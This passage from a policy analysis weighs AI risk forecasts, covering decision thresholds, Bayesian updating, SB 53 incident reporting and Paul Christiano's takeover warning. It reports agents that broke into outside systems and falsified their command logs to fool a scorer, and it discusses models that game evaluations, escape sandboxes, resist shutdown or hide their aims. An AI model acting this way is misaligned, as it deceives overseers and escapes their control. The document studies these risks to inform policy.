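The 2025 list included no prediction that agents would break into outside systems during tests. The new list covers more of these risks. One prediction is that a deployed agent will copy itself outside its environment and keep operating after somebody shuts down the original. Another is that an AI-led attack will steal the complete weights of a leading laboratory's closed model. A grader could recognise either event. A third prediction reads, in full, "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI, although the State of AI Report promises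 a named event, a threshold and a deadline.

Benaich's team says its worst recent miss was forecasting that investment in humanoid robots would trail off. Investment instead more than doubled, from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. The miss was an underestimate, although an investor in AI might be expected to exaggerate.

### Does commercial interest inflate forecasts?

AI companies have a reason to predict fast progress, since such predictions attract investors, customers and staff. Redwood argues that Amodei had an incentive both to predict fast progress and to imply afterwards that he had been right. His 90% prediction supports this, since both the error and the later claim that the prediction had come true favoured Anthropic. Cherny's "pretty much 100%" was also higher than the figure Anthropic later published.

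Discounting everything a company says by the same amount would be a mistake, however. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel wrongly dismissed a claim by the head of Google DeepMind about a Millennium Prize problem as corporate talk. A rival company solved the problem within a few months of the date he gave. People with less to sell have also made large underestimates. Redwood expected AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $100 billion by early May 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed that by August 2026.

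Commercial interest can also lead companies to understate danger. OpenAI, for example, has a reason to avoid High ratings because of the safeguards they require. Critics reply that warnings about powerful models are good publicity. At the Council on Foreign Relations, the interviewer told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing. Amodei replied that the company had delayed its first model by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out. That is his own account, but a costly delay is better evidence of sincerity than a warning. Reassurances can't be defended in the same way, because a company usually benefits if people believe its claim that its own risk is low.

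Inside information seems to have helped companies most when they described models they had already built or were about to finish, with OpenAI's warning about biology the clearest example. It helped less in predicting how quickly other people would use the technology. Altman's and Weil's predictions failed on this point, and Amodei's failed worst here. But Amodei also misjudged his own company's code, so access to the facts isn't enough if the speaker hasn't checked them.

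Redwood recommends trusting Anthropic's specific, written claims, which more people check before publication, and putting little trust in Amodei's casual remarks. The June figures support that distinction. Anthropic noted that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, while its published figure of more than 80% counted only merged lines.

Redwood also worried that criticism like its own would discourage companies from making specific predictions, and it promised to praise executives who made clear ones about the next three to twelve months. Clark's forecast about AI training its successor, reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), covers a longer period but has a deadline and a probability. With the probability taken as 60%, the squared gap will be 0.16 if the event happens by the end of 2028 and 0.36 if it doesn't.

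## How much weight policy should give a warning

Officials usually have to act on a warning, or ignore it, before anyone knows whether it was right. Decision theory offers a simple rule for this. A precaution is worth its cost C when the probability p that it averts a loss L satisfies

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the disaster would happen without the precaution and that the precaution would prevent it. If a serious break-in has a 20% chance of happening and a new safeguard would stop half of such break-ins, p is 10%, not 20%.

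Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and a forecaster puts the probability of the harm it guards against at 10%. After looking at the forecaster's record, sceptics lower that estimate to 5%, while admirers raise it to 20%.

| p | p × L when L = 50 | Worth a cost of 1? | p × L when L = 12 | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | yes | 0.6 | no |
| 10% | 5 | yes | 1.2 | yes |
| 20% | 10 | yes | 2.4 | yes |

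A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the loss, p, is greater than C/L, the cost of the precaution divided by the size of the loss. If the precaution costs 1 and the loss is 50, this threshold is 2%, low enough that both sceptics and admirers of the forecaster's record should support the precaution. If the loss is 12, the threshold is 8.3%, and the decision depends on the forecaster's accuracy. Checking a record is worth the effort mainly when the plausible values of p fall on both sides of C/L.

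### What a track record does to p

A forecaster's track record shows how often events happened when the forecaster gave them similar chances. Suppose an official thinks there is a two-in-three chance that events this forecaster calls 10% likely happen 5% of the time, and a one-in-three chance that they happen 20% of the time. The weighted average is 10%. The official then looks up ten earlier forecasts of 10% and applies Bayes' rule, which shifts belief towards whichever rate fits the results better. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the precaution always works.

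| Events that happened, out of ten | Revised p | Worth a cost of 1 when L = 12? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.2% | no |
| one | 9.5% | yes |
| three | 18.6% | yes |

This calculation assumes the ten events are independent, but forecasts about agents in a single year rarely are. If the ten results carry only as much information as three independent ones, a record with no events lowers p only to 8.4%, and the precaution is still barely worth taking. A short record should usually change p by less than people on either side of the argument want.

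### From capabilities to catastrophes

The calculation also assumes that the old forecasts and the new warning are of the same kind. Most resolved forecasts about agents are capability claims, while many of the warnings that governments have to weigh are about misbehaviour or catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues found no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more for predicting artificial general intelligence. They call trends in computing power and investment highly robust signals, and give specific dates a low rating. Even the high ratings concern how consistent and independent a signal is, not whether it has predicted anything correctly. (Language models drafted most of this review, and RAND staff directed, checked and revised it.)

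An official can weigh a warning by splitting it into steps. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that agents will be able to carry out some attack next year, a 20% chance that one will try if it can, and a 50% chance of serious damage if one tries. Multiplying these gives a 6% chance of serious damage. If the forecaster has usually underestimated capabilities, the official might raise the 60% to 90%, which raises the result to 9%. But past predictions provide almost no evidence about the 20%. If that figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 60%, the result ranges from 0.6% to 18%, even with the first estimate left at 60%.

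Better tests would narrow the middle figure, but test results are becoming harder to trust. In a November 2026 lecture, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said AI systems can notice they are being tested and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A low rate of misbehaviour in tests may therefore be partly due to models recognising the tests.

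Forecasts of the worst catastrophes will never have a useful track record. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that humanity can't learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterwards. A forecaster can accumulate correct predictions only by predicting that no such catastrophe will happen. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy was also almost unrelated to their beliefs about long-term risk.

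### The cost of false alarms

Acting on a mistaken warning wastes money and does other harm. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs that large companies can afford but start-ups can't, barriers to open-source development, and restrictions that hamper the use of AI for defence. These harms are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the research projects that people never started.

They also object that a big enough disaster can justify almost any spending. The rule above has this flaw, because if L is a million times C, a two-in-a-million chance is enough. A partial remedy is to compare precautions against the same disaster. L is then the same for all of them, so the best precaution is the one with the highest p for each pound spent. Supporters of a precaution then at least have to explain why it would work.

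False alarms may also make people ignore later warnings, though the evidence from tornado warnings is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher where the recent false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents took protective action.

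In May 1973 Israel called up reservists because Egypt seemed about to attack, but no attack came. When similar signs appeared that October, its leaders put off full mobilisation until a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. Historians give the cost of the earlier call-up as one of several reasons for the delay.

People who warn of a 10% risk can fairly reply, when nothing happens, that they expected nothing to happen nine times out of ten. Suppose ten precautions each cost $1 million and each have a 10% chance of averting a $50 million loss. Together they cost $10 million and avert $50 million in losses on average, though a critic could still call about nine of them wasted. If the 10% estimates were right and the risks were independent, it would take 29 warnings in a row without an event before the chance of such a run fell below 5%.

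A bad forecaster can use the same reply to excuse failed warnings for decades. It is worth considering only when the forecaster gave a numerical estimate in advance and kept a public list of all their warnings, including those that proved wrong.

### Warnings that change the outcome

A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm. Israel had this problem in 1973, when nobody could be sure whether the May mobilisation had deterred Egypt or been unnecessary.

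Conditional forecasts make such cases easier to grade and also supply the number used in the decision rule. Sarma and colleagues note that an official can learn little from an unconditional forecast of 20% about whether a particular policy would change the risk. If the risk is 30% under present safeguards and 10% with outside audits, p for the audits is the difference, 20%.

Counting attempts as well as successes would make it possible to score more of these forecasts. Suppose a forecaster predicts that agents will try to leave their sandboxes at least 40 times in a company's tests next year, and the company responds by strengthening the sandboxes. No agent gets out, but the logs record 55 attempts. The forecast was right about the agents' behaviour, and the company can show that its precaution worked.

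A warning can also increase the risk. Investors hear public warnings that superintelligence could be a year away, and such forecasts of rapid progress attract money and talent. Sarma and colleagues think this may speed up development.

### Triggers, preparations and bans

Policies differ in how much they depend on a forecast being right.

| Instrument | Example | Forecast it needs | If the forecast is wrong |
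|---|---|---|---|
| Rule triggered by measured capability | stricter security once a model can carry out a given attack | how fast capability will grow while people respond | protection arrives too late, or somewhat early |
| Reversible preparation | hiring government evaluators, writing emergency plans | only that the risk is plausible | officials can stop and lose part of the cost |
| Dated ban | no training above a set size before 2030 | when the danger starts and ends | years of cost for nothing, or a ban that ends too soon |

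For security, Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers based on capability, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it. But officials still need a forecast to set the trigger, because capability keeps growing while they respond. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, capability would grow about tenfold during a 12-month response, so officials would have to set the trigger at about a tenth of the dangerous level. If the doubling time were seven months, they could set it at about a third.

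Triggers can also fail because nobody acts on them. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have passed professional exams and outgrown difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy. They prefer triggers that make officials reconsider their assumptions to ones that set off an automatic response. One example is an AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks. METR's November tests put the best model at about one working week, so this trigger may be close to being met.

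Reversible preparations are worth more than the basic rule implies, because officials can learn more before spending the full amount. For example, the precaution that costs 1 against a loss of 12 has an expected net gain of 0.2 if officials pay for it all at once, given a two-in-three chance that p is 5% and a one-in-three chance that it is 20%. If they can instead spend 0.2 first, find out which value is right, and continue only if it is 20%, the expected net gain rises to 0.33, as long as the disaster doesn't arrive during the first stage.

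Bans with fixed dates are the most vulnerable to bad forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, moved his forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. A law based on either set of dates would soon have relied on a forecast he no longer held. A ban that ends when companies meet a stated condition, such as passing a security audit, avoids much of this problem.

### What incident reporting could supply

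Forecasters can't learn from outcomes that companies don't disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad policies if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. It includes incident reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds the same in the New York and Illinois laws.

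Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The speed of a report matters less than which incidents count. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), shows why. An incident has to fit one of four descriptions:

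- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion of damage, materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

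The break-in injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. The fourth description comes closest to fitting, because the agents falsified records of their own commands. But they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and for the description to apply, the state would also have had to find a higher risk of catastrophe.

The deadlines also start at discovery. The three Claude break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 went back as far as April, but the company found them only in its July review and published within days, so neither deadline would have brought the news out much sooner. The deadlines could have made more difference for Gemini. Google learned of its model's break-ins at the end of July, and the public found out in September. With a broader definition, Google would have had to report them to California by mid-August and to New York in early August.

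Forecasters would still have learned nothing at that point, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised annual totals. CalMatters (2025) reports that even the versions shared with legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets. An annual total could resolve a question such as "Will California count more than five incidents in 2027?", but a grader could not use it to determine whether an agent was in a test or had its safeguards on.

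The required report covers only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. IST found that companies' own disclosures in summer 2026 varied widely in detail, and asked what a standard form should look like. A form that forecasters could use would add the date of discovery, the state of the safeguards, the agent's instructions and the number of similar runs in which nothing went wrong, which is needed to calculate an incident rate.

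State officials could read the confidential reports and answer a fixed list of forecasting questions with "yes" or "no". This would give forecasters a record without revealing how any attack worked.

California may change SB 53. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In November the state's attorney general sued the company over the same incident, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). SB 53 requires a yearly review of how it defines the models and developers it covers, but not of how it defines a critical safety incident.

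### Christiano's three-year warning

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. On 9 November he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and running the world, with anyone who objected as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A week later, he gave shorter-term figures in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, speaking in a personal capacity.

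| Claim | Probability | Condition | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | "something like a coin flip" | development continues as fast as possible | November 2029 |
| AI takeover | nearer 10% than 1% | none | November 2027 |
| AI takeover | significantly more than 10% | no precautions that slow developers much | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | about one in three | no slowdown | November 2027 |

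The figures are reasonably consistent. A constant risk of about 21% a year reaches 50% in three years. That is "significantly more" than 10% a year, and Christiano said much of the risk lies later in the period. The figures are also far higher than most other estimates. The median national security practitioner in IST's survey gave a 33% chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years.

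*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. He thinks securing them would take months, possibly six to twelve. Suppose this pause would prevent a fifth of the 10% risk. It would then lower the risk by 2 percentage points, and would be worthwhile if a takeover would be more than 50 times as bad as the pause. If Christiano's figure is ten times too high, a takeover would have to be more than 500 times as bad. Most people would judge the end of human self-government to be at least that bad, so his accuracy matters less here than whether the pause would work. A sceptic could argue that rivals would catch up, or that the pause would prevent much less than a fifth of the risk.

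The three-year forecast will be almost impossible to score. If a takeover happens, there may be nobody left who can score it. If none happens, a 50% forecast gets a squared error of 0.25, the same as a guess made with no information. And if governments slow AI down, as Christiano hopes, the forecast can't be tested, because it assumes that development continues at full speed.

Predictions about earlier steps would be more useful. Each of these could resolve by November 2027:

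- METR estimates that a leading company is making AI progress at least four times as fast as in the past. Its estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about twice.
- In blind trials, AI outperforms experienced staff in nine out of ten office jobs, including some in which good work is hard to check automatically.
- A company confirms that an agent in ordinary use tried to stop staff from shutting it down.
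- Investigators document an agent recruiting people to help it evade its developer, which Christiano told his Toronto audience a powerful AI could do.
- Intruders steal a leading model's weights or the main methods used to train it.

The first two would test the forecast of superintelligence, and the next two would test whether AI systems resist control. The theft would support Christiano's case for a pause but provide little evidence about AI systems' goals.

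An older prediction of Christiano's could provide another test. Sarma and colleagues describe how he argued in 2018 that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. If superintelligence arrives in 2027 and output then doubles within a year, his prediction will have failed.

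Intermediate predictions help a reader judge between Christiano and his critics only if the two sides disagree about them. Suppose he gives the shutdown case a 60% chance, a critic gives it 10%, and a reader starts by thinking each equally likely to be right. If it happens, the reader should put about 86% on Christiano's view, and if it doesn't, about 31%. A prediction that AI will find more software flaws next year would barely change the reader's estimate, because both sides expect it to come true.

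The hardest warning to weigh is that an AI will hide its aims until it is strong enough to win. Someone who expects this can explain away a year without signs of resistance, so Christiano would need to say in advance how likely he thinks visible warning signs are. In his first lecture, he said that recent events were roughly what one might expect "shortly before something really bad" happened. This comparison would be much stronger evidence if he had published a list of those events, with probabilities, a year earlier.
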